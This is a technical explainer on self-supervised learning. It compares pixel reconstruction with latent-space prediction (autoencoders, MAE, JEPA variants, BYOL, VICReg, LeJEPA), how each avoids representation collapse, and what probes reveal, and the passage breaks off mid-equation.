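# Latent-space prediction versus pixel reconstruction: the internal structure each produces

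## Training a network to rebuild pixels or to predict its own features

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The designer hides part of each example and trains the network to predict it, so the hidden part serves as the correct answer. Language models learn this way, by predicting missing or upcoming words. With images and video, the network can predict the pixels of the hidden part, which is called *pixel reconstruction*, or a description of the hidden part that it computes itself, which is called *latent prediction*. The choice matters a good deal to people who build *world models*, which are learned models of how an environment changes, often in response to actions.

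The example used throughout is a three-second video of a ball rolling from left to right in front of a hedge on a windy day. A few numbers describe the ball's position, speed and apparent size. The hedge has thousands of leaves, each moving in its own way, and they fill most of the frame. After watching the first second, a person can predict fairly precisely where the ball will be in the third, but not where each leaf will be.

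### The parts of the network

An *encoder* converts the frames into a vector, or a set of vectors, that the rest of the system uses in their place. This output, called the *latent representation* or latent, can be far smaller than the input. Kosova and Croce (2026), in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, trained encoders that turn eight small colour frames, 169,344 numbers in all, into 1,176 numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance. One of them comes to track the speed of the ball only if doing so lowers the error during training.

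A *decoder* maps a latent back to pixels. A *predictor* maps one latent to another, for example from the latent of the video's first second to that of its third.

### The two losses

Training adjusts the weights of a network so as to shrink a number called the loss. The oldest design of interest here, the autoencoder, sends a frame x through an encoder E and a decoder D and compares what comes out with what went in:

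loss = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖²

E(x) is the latent and D(E(x)) is the rebuilt frame. The double bars and the square mean that we subtract one frame from the other pixel by pixel, square each difference and add up the results. Every pixel counts equally, whether it shows a leaf or a ball.

An autoencoder with a roomy latent can get a perfect score by copying. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that such a network will also rebuild inputs unlike anything in its training data, so a low error is no sign that it has learned what the data are like. One remedy is to make the latent small. Another is to hide most of the picture, so that there is nothing to copy from. This is the *masked autoencoder*, or MAE. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into 196 square patches, hid three quarters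 of them at random and gave the encoder only the rest. A small decoder then received the latents of the visible patches, plus a placeholder for each hidden patch that marked its position, and filled in the missing pixels. Leaving aside a constant for the size of a patch, the loss is

loss = (1/n) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the true content of hidden patch i, x̂ᵢ is the decoder's guess, and the sum runs over the n hidden patches. The high proportion matters. A network can fill a small hole in a hedge by extending the texture around it, and learns little from doing so. After training, He and colleagues threw the decoder away and kept the encoder.

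A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, keeps the hiding and has no decoder. Assran and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, built a version for still images, I-JEPA. One encoder, E, receives only the visible part of the image. A second encoder, Ē, receives the whole image and computes a latent for every patch, hidden ones included. The predictor P takes the latents of the visible part and the position of a hidden patch, and estimates the latent that Ē computed there:

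loss = Σ ‖P(E(visible part), i) − Ē(x)ᵢ‖²

The term before the minus sign is the prediction for hidden patch i, and the term after it is the target. (I-JEPA predicts four blocks of patches per image and averages over the blocks.) Pixels are used only as input and do not appear in the error. The weights of Ē are a running average of the weights of E. This is meant to prevent *collapse*, in which the encoder gives every input the same latent and prediction becomes trivial. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) applied the design to video under the name V-JEPA. They hid about 90% of each clip and used the absolute error because they found it more stable, so the design does not depend on squaring the error.

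Both kinds of training can involve predicting something unseen, so it is misleading to call only one of them predictive. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the same predictor design forecasts the next frame's latent from the current latent and an action, and only the loss differs between variants. One variant decodes the forecast and compares the resulting picture with the real next frame. Another compares the forecast directly with the real next frame's latent. A third, contrastive variant trains the forecast to pick out the true next frame among alternatives.

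### Reading a latent with a probe

Researchers can't tell how fast the ball is going by looking at a latent, so the standard tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to estimate the speed from the latent. They freeze the encoder, collect latents for many clips in which they know the true speed, and train the probe on them. If its estimates are accurate on new clips, the latent contains the speed in a form that the probe can use. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the latent by a weight and adds up the products. *Accessibility* is how simple a probe can be and still recover the quantity. A latent may contain the ball's speed in a form that only a large, nonlinear probe can recover.

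Kosova and Croce trained two encoders of identical design on video of a simulated walking figure, one as an autoencoder and one as a JEPA. They then fitted a linear probe to each to recover 24 numbers that describe the figure's body, such as the orientation and velocity of its parts. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The autoencoder scored 0.78 and the JEPA 0.47, which is the opposite of what we would see if latent prediction captured the physics more cleanly.

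The order reversed when Kosova and Croce trained a model of the dynamics on each kind of latent and let it run forward on its own output for 47 steps. With the JEPA's latents, the average error was 6.5 times that of a forecast corrected at every step. With the autoencoder's, it was 8.0 times. These are small models in one simulated environment, and the figures may not hold for larger models. They do suggest that which representation is better depends on what it is used for.

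Image researchers more often probe for the category of an object than for its physics. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Assran and colleagues report 79.3% accuracy for a linear probe on I-JEPA and 77.2% for one on a masked autoencoder of the same size, though I-JEPA made less than a fifth as many passes through the data. But probe scores depend on the decoder's design as well as the loss. He and colleagues raised the linear-probe accuracy of their masked autoencoder from 65.5% to 73.5% just by deepening the decoder from one block to eight. They argue that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in rebuilding pixels, and that a deeper decoder takes over that work from the encoder. When they retrained the whole encoder for the task instead of freezing it, the two versions scored 84.8% and 84.9%. A probe can show that a quantity is recoverable from a latent, but not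 that the network uses it.

### The argument against predicting pixels

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for latent prediction. Meta AI's summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), uses the example of driving a car. A driver has to anticipate what other cars will do but does not need to predict the position of individual leaves in the trees by the road. The world is only partly predictable, and many of its unpredictable details do not matter for the task at hand.

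A network that predicts pixels must output something for every leaf of a hedge in the wind, even when it can't predict how the leaves will move. Bardes and colleagues say that prediction in pixel space uses a significant share of the model's capacity and computing to capture low-level detail. Much of that effort can't succeed because, as Dawid and LeCun observe, there are many ways to fill a gap in an image and the model can output only one. With a squared error, the best single output is the average of all the possibilities, which for the hedge is a green blur. Latent prediction can avoid this problem because the encoder can drop details that are hard to predict, such as the leaves, and the predictor then doesn't have to predict them.

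The argument assumes that the unpredictable details are roughly the unimportant ones. This is true of leaves but not of a pedestrian who may or may not step off the kerb, and an encoder that drops whatever is hard to predict could also drop information about the pedestrian's next move. LeCun's proposal addresses this by giving the predictor an extra variable whose values range over the plausible outcomes. In I-JEPA and V-JEPA, however, the extra input carries only the position of the hidden region, so neither can represent alternative futures in this way.

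Early comparisons favoured latent prediction, but by uneven margins. Bardes and colleagues trained networks of the same size on the same two million videos to predict either pixels or latent features. Latent prediction scored 73.7% against 68.6% on Kinetics-400, an action-recognition test in which appearance often reveals the answer, but only 66.2% against 66.0% on Something-Something-v2, where the answer depends on motion. The second gap would be surprisingly small if the main benefit of latent prediction were a better grasp of motion. A newer evaluation, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), gives stronger support for latent prediction. It paired every frozen encoder with an identical predictor and planner, and only the systems with latent-prediction encoders could still plan when the input images were degraded.

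### The case for pixels

One argument for predicting pixels is that the recording fixes the target, so on a given set of clips a lower error means a better prediction of the next frame. In latent prediction, the network's own encoder produces the target, so the error can fall either because the predictor has improved or because the latents have become easier to predict. The error alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

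Pixel reconstruction also discards nothing by design. If the latent omits the ball, the rebuilt frame lacks it and the loss rises, though only slightly if the ball is small. A network with limited capacity will still drop some details, but the objective never rewards it for making the target simpler. This is useful when nobody knows yet which details will matter. It is also not obvious that a more abstract target helps in itself. Kaiming He and colleagues replaced pixels with discrete codes from a separately trained network and got 85.3% accuracy on ImageNet after retraining the encoder for the task, compared with 85.4% using normalised pixels.

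Another advantage of reconstructing pixels is that people can look at the output. He et al. print their reconstructions beside the originals, so a reader can see where the network's predictions are wrong and that the wrong ones are often plausible. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, names interpretation alongside learning as a reason for having a decoder. A JEPA produces no such picture, so someone has to fit a probe or train a decoder afterwards to find out where it predicts the ball will be.

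### Who pursues which approach in late 2026

LeCun now pursues this approach outside Meta. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, and his new company, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion seed round to build world models. AMI is saying little about products. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and one of the V-JEPA researchers, said the company was still researching and building, according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report. *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report by Leiphone on LeCun's keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV 2026, reports that he advised researchers to give up on generative models.

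*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model on both latent prediction and robot actions. It reports 89.7% success on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs.

Most of the other well-known world models generate pictures. Leiphone, writing in September 2026, grouped them by what their makers expect to work. The makers of Sora and Genie expect physical regularities to emerge once generated video is realistic enough. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, builds in 3D consistency, and Nvidia's Cosmos and Omniverse supply simulated environments where robots can practice. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), announced on 1 September, produces up to a minute of video from one or more images, along with explicit 3D scenes. The newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* reported that the company had released it to developers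 by November. However, a model that generates pictures need not have learned from a pixel error. It can do nearly all its computation on latents and decode only at the end, so these commercial groups do not correspond exactly to the two losses.

### What might differ inside the network

Suppose two networks are trained on the same million clips of balls and hedges, one with each loss. We can first compare whether each network's latent retains information about the leaves and the ball. If it retains the ball, we can test what a probe can read out, and whether a linear probe is enough to recover the ball's speed. The latents may also be organised differently. Position, speed and colour might sit in separate parts that a person could read or change one at a time, or they might be spread across every number in the latent.

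A network has something like a goal if it represents an outcome and selects its outputs by whether they bring that outcome about. Both losses measure only error, not whether the network achieves an outcome in the world, and people disagree about whether training to reduce that error would lead a network to develop goals.

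## What counts as latent prediction, and how collapse is avoided

An autoencoder measures its error in pixels against a fixed recording, while a JEPA measures its error in latents against a target that changes during training. Many methods resemble the autoencoder in one of these respects and the JEPA in the other, so it helps to classify a method separately by the space in which it measures error and by what determines its target.

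Some older systems predict targets computed by a separate, frozen network. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* describes BEiT, which learns to predict a code for each hidden patch of an image. A separate autoencoder assigns the codes, and its weights stay frozen while BEiT trains. Bardes and colleagues cite several video systems that predict the future features of a frozen encoder. These systems don't predict pixels, and training them doesn't change their targets. They still count as latent prediction because the definition does not depend on which network computes the target, although that choice greatly affects training.

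### Why a self-computed target permits collapse

Suppose a single encoder E computes both sides of the comparison, and training adjusts it freely:

loss = ‖P(E(visible part), i) − E(x)ᵢ‖

If E outputs the same vector for every clip, the predictor only has to learn that vector, and the loss falls to zero. An encoder that tracks the ball cannot achieve a lower loss. An autoencoder with a constant latent would have a high loss because it would output the same picture for every clip. A predictor of frozen features would also have a high loss if its latent were constant, because the frozen features differ from clip to clip.

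Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the latents vary but only within a small subspace. For example, a latent of a thousand numbers might change only with the frame's overall brightness. This is harder to notice because the latents still differ, but a probe could not recover the ball's speed from them.

Latent prediction is attractive because the encoder can discard information, and collapse is the extreme case, in which it discards everything. Discarding the leaves makes the target easier to predict, and discarding the ball as well makes it easier still. A remedy has to stop the encoder from discarding everything while letting it discard some things, and none of the remedies in use contains any information about which things matter.

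### Negatives

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, kept the prediction in latent space but turned it into a multiple-choice test. Their network summarises the past of a recording in a context vector c. It then receives N candidate latents. One comes from the true future, and the other N − 1, the *negatives*, come from elsewhere. Each candidate z gets a score s(z, c) = zᵀWc, where W is a learned matrix. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

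loss = −log [ exp s(z⁺, c) / Σⱼ exp s(zⱼ, c) ]

where z⁺ is the latent of the true future and the sum runs over all N candidates. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the encoder collapses, every candidate gets the same score, the fraction is 1/N and the loss is log N, which is what random guessing would earn. Many later contrastive methods use a similarity measure such as the cosine, divided by a constant called the temperature, in place of the learned matrix. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, give the loss in this form.

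The encoder needs to keep only the information that helps distinguish the right answer from the negatives, so the choice of negatives affects what it learns. If they come from other videos, the network can find the right answer by recognising the hedge and can ignore the ball. The general look of the hedge doesn't help when the negatives come from other moments of the same video, so the ball's position becomes useful. Van den Oord and colleagues found a similar effect in speech: a linear probe identified 65.2% of speech sounds when all the negatives came from the same recording, but only 57.3% when they all came from other recordings by a mix of speakers.

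Photographs have a similar shortcut. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so a contrastive network can match them by colour alone unless the designer distorts the colours. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained a contrastive network called SimCLR on crops with no other distortion, and its probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 40.3%. Their method, BYOL, uses no negatives and fell less, from 72.5% to 59.4%. SimCLR also got worse quickly as they reduced the number of images per training step, probably because this left fewer negatives.

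### A target network that changes slowly

BYOL keeps two copies of the encoder. The online copy, with weights θ, receives one altered version of a photograph. With the help of a predictor, it estimates the latent that the target copy, with weights ξ, computes from another version. After each training step the target moves a little towards the online copy:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.99, the target network moves 1% of the way toward the online network at each update. BYOL also stops the gradient at the target. When the training algorithm computes how to change the weights to lower the loss, it treats the target as a constant, so it never adjusts the target to make it easier to predict.

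Gögl and Yau (2026) point out in *Var-JEPA* that neither the stopped gradient nor the moving average removes the constant solution from the objective, where it still has zero loss. They change the path that training takes, and Grill and colleagues give a reason to expect that path to lead away from collapse. If the predictor is optimal for the current online latent, the remaining error is the variance in the target that the online latent doesn't explain. Discarding information from the online latent can't reduce this error, so the gradient favours keeping whatever helps to predict the target. The moving average then passes this information on to the target, slowly enough for the predictor to keep up.

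Their experiments largely fit this account. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would score about 0.1%.

| Variant of BYOL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target is a random network that never changes (τ = 1) | 18.8% |
| Moving average, τ = 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Moving average, τ = 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Moving average, τ = 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Target copied from the online network at every step (τ = 0) | 0.3% |
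| Moving average, but no predictor | 0.2% |

The accuracy in the first row is surprisingly high, since the random network scores only 1.4% when probed directly. Training an encoder to predict the output of a bad one can produce a better encoder. Grill and colleagues got the idea for BYOL from this result. They also found that the moving average is not strictly necessary. Accuracy was 66.5% when they copied the encoder's weights to the target at every step and made the predictor learn faster than the encoder. Keeping the predictor close to its optimum seems to be what matters.

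*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact theory of the start of training. It analyses a JEPA made of linear maps, close to the collapsed state in which all latents are zero. For each pattern in the data, one term in the equations makes the pattern's trace in the latent grow and another makes it shrink. The ratio of the growth term to the shrinkage term is μ. Patterns with μ above 1 escape collapse and those with μ below 1 die out, so the number that escape limits how many dimensions the latent can come to use. Doubling the predictor's initial weights doubles the growth term but quadruples the shrinkage term, which halves μ. More than 800 training runs on tabular data supported the predicted boundary.

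In this linear model, the speed of the moving average affects how fast a pattern escapes the collapsed state, but not whether it does. This seems at odds with the 0.3% in the table, probably because the theory covers only the region near the collapsed state, where the predictor barely changes, while Grill and colleagues' explanation concerns the predictor keeping pace throughout training.

I-JEPA and V-JEPA avoid collapse in the same way, but they hide regions of the input instead of altering photographs. Bardes and colleagues adapt the argument about unexplained variance to V-JEPA's absolute error and likewise conclude that the encoder should capture as much information about the video as it can.

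With a stopped gradient, if the target encoder's latents describe the leaves, the loss stays high, and training can't lower it by directly erasing them. The target encoder may still lose the leaves indirectly, because it inherits the online encoder's weights, and the online encoder doesn't lower the loss by computing features that don't help prediction. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) describes a pressure on the target encoder to output only what the visible part can predict. This usual explanation for why latent prediction would discard the leaves better describes methods that let the gradient through on both sides.

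### Variance and covariance penalties

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, do let it through, and add two penalties that a collapsed encoder would incur. For a batch of images, each with a latent of d numbers z₁ to z_d, the penalties are

variance penalty = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε))

covariance penalty = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)²

where ε is a tiny constant. The full loss is 25 times the squared distance between the latents of two versions of the same image, plus 25 times the variance penalty and once the covariance penalty, both applied to each version.

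The variance penalty is positive whenever one of the numbers varies too little across the batch, which rules out complete collapse. It uses the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance itself vanishes as the latents draw together, when they most need to be pushed apart. The variance penalty alone would still allow all d numbers to be copies of the ball's horizontal position, so the covariance penalty increases when numbers duplicate each other. VICReg, which uses no predictor, moving average or negatives, scored 73.2% on ImageNet, against 74.3% for BYOL with the same type of encoder. *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2024) applied the penalties to a JEPA that predicts the future of a video, and they prevented collapse there too.

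These penalties have two limits. First, they act on the output of an extra network placed after the encoder, and VICReg discards that network after training. The encoder's own output, which is the latent people then use, need not satisfy the penalties, although VICReg's experiments suggest that some of the decorrelation carries over. Second, uncorrelated numbers can still depend on one another. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of two numbers whose joint plot forms the letter X. Each follows a bell curve and their covariance is zero, so VICReg imposes no penalty, yet the size of one number determines the size of the other.

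### SIGReg, the Gaussian regulariser

LeJEPA constrains the whole distribution of latents with a regulariser, SIGReg, which pushes the latents of each batch towards a standard Gaussian, a distribution with the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this shape minimises a probe's worst-case error when the probe's task isn't known in advance.

Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg tests its shadows. It picks a random direction and projects every latent in the batch onto it, which gives one number u per image. It then compares the distribution of these numbers with a bell curve:

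T = n ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

Here n is the number of images, φ(t) is the average of exp(itu) over the batch, exp(−t²/2) is the value of that average for a standard bell curve, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. SIGReg averages T over many directions (about a thousand in the recommended settings) and draws new ones at every step. A theorem of Cramér and Wold justifies this method, because it implies that a distribution whose projections all follow the standard bell curve must be a standard Gaussian. If the encoder collapses completely, the projected numbers are all equal and T is large.

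The full loss is

loss = (1 − λ) · (distance between views) + λ · SIGReg

where the views are different crops of one image, the distance runs from each crop's latent to the average latent of the larger crops, and λ is usually 0.05. Balestriero and LeCun could then remove the predictor, the stopped gradient and the second network, and a linear probe on one of their large ImageNet models reached 79%. Without SIGReg, removing the predictor and the second network left accuracy at chance. LeJEPA's loss is also more informative than that of earlier JEPAs. Its rank correlation with probe accuracy was about 85%, which partly answers the complaint that a falling error in latent space shows nothing about quality.

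*LeVJEPA* (2026) applied the same recipe to video and says that an explicit constraint on the distribution excludes collapse. Das and Chaudhari's results in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) suggest that this claim is too strong, because SIGReg can miss partial collapse. They constructed batches of 256 latents that varied in only 32 of their 64 dimensions, and adjusted them to lower SIGReg's value. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as Gaussian, and it accepted every batch when the latents varied in 48 dimensions.

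Sampling noise can hide partial collapse from SIGReg, which has to detect that the spread of the projected numbers differs from one direction to another. With 48 of 64 dimensions in use, the variance of that spread across directions is about 0.010, but with 256 images, chance alone produces about 0.008. Using more images helps, though testing more directions doesn't. With 1,024 images per batch, the test rejected the collapsed batches.

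Das and Chaudhari also found that the latents of a trained LeJEPA don't follow a standard Gaussian, and they argue that the two terms of its loss conflict. Ambiguous images, whose crops look like different things, add most to the distance between views, and training can reduce their contribution by shortening their vectors. A vector's length then depends on its direction, which can't happen in a standard Gaussian. Their regulariser constrains lengths and directions separately and lets one depend on the other. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher. An exact Gaussian therefore seems unnecessary for good features, and theoretical results that assume one may not describe networks trained in practice.

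### Hard cases

Many image and video generators use *latent diffusion*. An autoencoder first learns to rebuild pixels, usually with extra losses that sharpen textures, and its weights are then frozen. A second network learns to remove artificial noise from the autoencoder's latents. Its error is computed in latent space, so by the first question it does latent prediction. But the latents were learned by rebuilding pixels, and if they describe the leaves, the second network has to model the leaves. Freezing the encoder also prevents collapse. If the encoder were trained to reduce the second network's error, it could output a constant, and separating noise from a known constant is trivial.

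Dreamer, a family of systems that learn to act by practising inside a world model, combines latent prediction and pixel reconstruction losses in a single training stage. At each step, a predictor forecasts a distribution over the next latent from the current latent and an action. An encoder computes another distribution after seeing the actual next frame, and one term of the loss penalizes the difference between the two. That term alone would permit collapse. Dreamer's loss also includes a reward-prediction term and the error of a decoder that rebuilds the frame, so pixels largely determine what the latent contains. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, identify this reliance on a pixel decoder as what separates such latent dynamics from a JEPA.

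MuZero, the DeepMind system that mastered Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules, fits neither latent-space prediction nor pixel reconstruction. It runs a learned model forward in latent space, and from each latent it predicts the reward, the eventual return and the move its search would choose. The loss compares only these three predictions with their targets, so it has no term that compares one latent with another or reconstructs the board or screen. A collapsed encoder would fail because different positions lead to different rewards and moves, so how much the latent retains depends on the task. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) places MuZero near the far end of a spectrum that runs from latents faithful to the image to latents that keep only what a task needs.

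DINO-WM is easier to classify. It takes its latents from DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without labels. It keeps that encoder frozen and trains only a predictor of how the latents change when a robot acts. The error is computed in latent space, against targets that stay fixed during training. DINO-WM isn't at risk of collapse because DINOv2's training had already prevented it with a slowly updated target network. But because the encoder is frozen, DINO-WM can't learn to drop the leaves if DINOv2 kept them, or recover a detail that DINOv2 lost.

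Gögl and Yau argue in Var-JEPA that the separation between JEPAs and generative models is "largely rhetorical rather than structural". They start from a generative model in which the visible data and the hidden data each have a latent, and the hidden data's latent is predicted from the visible data's latent and an extra random variable. Standard methods for training such models produce a loss with five terms. Two terms reconstruct the visible and hidden data from their latents, and two keep the visible data's latent and the extra variable close to a standard Gaussian. The fifth penalises the gap between the predicted distribution of the hidden data's latent and the distribution the encoder computes. In this term, the predictor plays the same role as in a JEPA.

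Gögl and Yau are right about how the components connect, but the reconstruction terms help prevent collapse. Giakoumoglou and colleagues apply much the same mathematics to images without a decoder. Their model, S-JEPA, can represent several plausible contents for a hidden region, which I-JEPA can't. But the remaining penalty limits only what the extra variable carries and doesn't constrain the encoder. Collapse is therefore a risk again, and S-JEPA still needs the slowly updated target network to avoid it, which is a substantial difference between the two kinds of model. Gögl and Yau tested Var-JEPA on simulated and tabular data, so we don't yet know how it would treat a hedge.

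### Placing the methods

| Method | Where it measures the error | What fixes the target | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, MAE | Pixels | The recording | The target itself |
| Contrastive predictive coding | Latents, as scores | The encoder being trained | Negatives |
| BYOL, I-JEPA, V-JEPA | Latents | A slow average of the encoder | Stopped gradient, moving average, predictor |
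| VICReg | Latents | The encoder being trained | Variance and covariance penalties |
| LeJEPA, LeVJEPA | Latents | The encoder being trained | SIGReg |
| DINO-WM | Latents | A frozen encoder, trained without pixel reconstruction | The frozen target |
| Latent diffusion, second stage | Latents | A frozen encoder, trained to rebuild pixels | The frozen target |
| Dreamer | Pixels, latents and rewards | The recording, the encoder being trained and the environment | Mainly the pixel decoder |
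| MuZero | Rewards, returns and moves | The environment and MuZero's own search | Differences in reward and best move |
| Var-JEPA | Input data and latents | The recording and the encoder being trained | The decoders |

Some methods don't fit the split between pixel and latent prediction. MuZero predicts neither pixels nor latents. Dreamer and Var-JEPA do both kinds of prediction. VICReg and LeJEPA have no predictor for images and instead pull the embeddings of two views of the same image together, so they only loosely count as prediction methods.

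The second question also has intermediate answers. In BYOL, τ sets where the target falls between frozen and fully self-computed, and accuracy peaked at intermediate values. *Human-JEPA* (2026), a model trained on videos and images of people, uses both kinds of target in one loss. The targets for hidden patches come from a slowly updated encoder. Those for visible patches come from a frozen copy of the initial network, to keep the model from losing fine spatial detail during training.

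The most useful distinction for understanding what a network keeps is whether pixel error ever helped train its encoder. It did for Dreamer and latent diffusion, so their latents belong with the autoencoder's, even though both systems predict in latent space. DINO-WM's latents belong with those of the JEPAs. Comparing Dreamer with V-JEPA reveals little about the two losses, because the systems also differ in reward, data and how they avoid collapse. Experiments that change only the target are more informative.

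## Why pixel errors favour high-variance detail

An encoder with a small latent has to discard some information about its input, and the loss determines which information it discards. An example with three features and a latent that can hold only one is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Three features and one slot

Suppose every frame of a video is the sum of three fixed pixel patterns, each multiplied by a number, or feature, that changes over time. The features are the position of an object, the state of a texture behind it, and camera noise, and they vary independently. The patterns are equally strong and don't overlap, so a feature's variance measures how much it changes the pixels. Its correlation from one frame to the next measures how predictable it is. The encoder, decoder and predictor are all linear, and the latent is a single number. Because the features are independent,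 a latent that mixes them does no better than one that encodes the best single feature.

| Feature | Variance | Correlation with next frame | Error removed, rebuilding the same frame | Error removed, predicting the next frame's pixels | Error left, predicting a whitened latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Texture | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1 |

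An autoencoder that rebuilds the same frame stores the noise rather than the position because this reduces the error more, regardless of how predictable either one is. With an empty latent, the error would be the total variance, 26. Storing the noise cuts it to 10, while storing the position cuts it only to 25.

If the decoder has to output the next frame instead, storing the noise doesn't help. The best forecast of a feature is its current value times its correlation between frames, which removes variance equal to the correlation squared times the feature's variance. This is 0.5² × 9 = 2.25 for the texture and 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 for the position, so the latent keeps the texture even though the position is far more predictable.

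A whitened latent has a variance of 1 in every dimension, whatever it encodes, and its dimensions are uncorrelated. VICReg's penalties and SIGReg both push latents towards this condition. The remaining prediction error is then 1 minus the squared correlation between the latent and its prediction. This error is lowest when the latent encodes the object's position, even though the object changes few pixels.

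A pixel loss makes a network store noise only when the network has to rebuild input it has seen. A masked autoencoder predicts hidden patches, and storing noise doesn't reduce its error because it can't infer the noise in a hidden patch from the visible ones. Arguments against pixel losses often treat rebuilding and predicting as the same thing. The milder fault of pixel prediction is that it rewards features for their size in pixels as well as their predictability.

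Small changes to the example alter the result. If the object were larger and its position had a variance of 3, predicting the next frame's pixels would favour the position over the texture, by 2.43 to 2.25. With a second slot, the next-frame pixel model would keep both the texture and the position, as latent prediction would. The autoencoder would need a third slot to keep the position. The choice of loss therefore matters most when the latent is small.

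The example also represents the texture as a single number. The leaves of a real hedge move separately, so any one slot may capture only a small part of the hedge's variance, even if the total is huge. A linear network trained on pixels might then store the ball first, because the order depends on how much variance a single slot can capture.

### What a classifier needs from a photograph

For real images, Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how far the high-variance part of the picture is the useful part. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in pixel space along which a set of images varies most and ranks them by variance. A linear autoencoder with k slots keeps the top k directions. They removed some of the directions from every image in TinyImagenet, a collection of small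 labelled photographs, and trained a classifier on what remained. With the top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, it reached 45% accuracy. With the bottom directions, which hold only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly.)

This result is in tension with the usual complaint that pixel losses waste capacity on fine detail. In photographs, most of the variance comes from broad areas of light and dark, and little comes from fine edges, many of which a classifier needs. A pixel loss favours whatever changes many pixels by a large amount, which may be a flickering hedge in one video and the colour of the sky in another.

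The mismatch between reconstruction and classification depended on the images. For images without a background, both tasks needed much the same directions, even when the latent was only a fifth the size of the input. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution increased the mismatch. On TinyImagenet, the overlap between the two sets of directions grew only in proportion to the size of the latent.

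Balestriero and LeCun tracked several deep autoencoders during training and found that they learned the highest-variance directions first and the lowest-variance ones exponentially more slowly. Reconstructions therefore look good long before the latent becomes much use to a classifier. This would explain why a masked autoencoder's accuracy on ImageNet is still rising after 1,600 passes through the data. The supporting theorem is narrower than the experiments, showing only that the linear analysis describes a nonlinear autoencoder with a high-capacity encoder at the start of training, or throughout training if the decoder is linear.

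Another of their experiments shows that an autoencoder with enough capacity can encode the features a classifier needs, but that a pixel loss does very little to encourage this. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories and added a classification loss to one of each pair. The extra loss left the reconstruction error unchanged on both training and test images. Among networks with the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

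Corrupting the input can counter the preference for high-variance detail, depending on the corruption. In the linear case, Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel does not change how useful the latent is for any later task. Such noise hurts low-variance directions at least as much as high-variance ones, so their ranking by variance stays the same. Masking can change the ranking because it removes groups of neighbouring pixels, which the network has to infer from the rest of the image. In their linear calculations, masking helped on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. On a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification already relied on similar features, masking did harm unless the masks were single pixels. The best mask size varied between datasets and is difficult to choose without knowing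 the later task.

### How much the designer has to know

Most joint-embedding methods for images depend on augmentations, the crops and distortions that turn one photograph into two views. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved linear versions of both approaches exactly to find how good the augmentations have to be. Their reconstruction model reconstructs the original from an augmented example. The joint-embedding model brings the latents of two augmented views together while keeping the latents whitened. It has no predictor and no slowly updated target, which makes it closer to VICReg than to I-JEPA.

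Let C be the covariance matrix of the original data and Σ the covariance that augmentation adds. Let S be the covariance of the augmented data, and G the covariance that remains after averaging each example over its augmentations. The best encoders with k slots are

reconstruction: E = T Pₖᵀ (C + Σ)^(−1/2)

joint embedding: W = U Qₖᵀ S^(−1/2)

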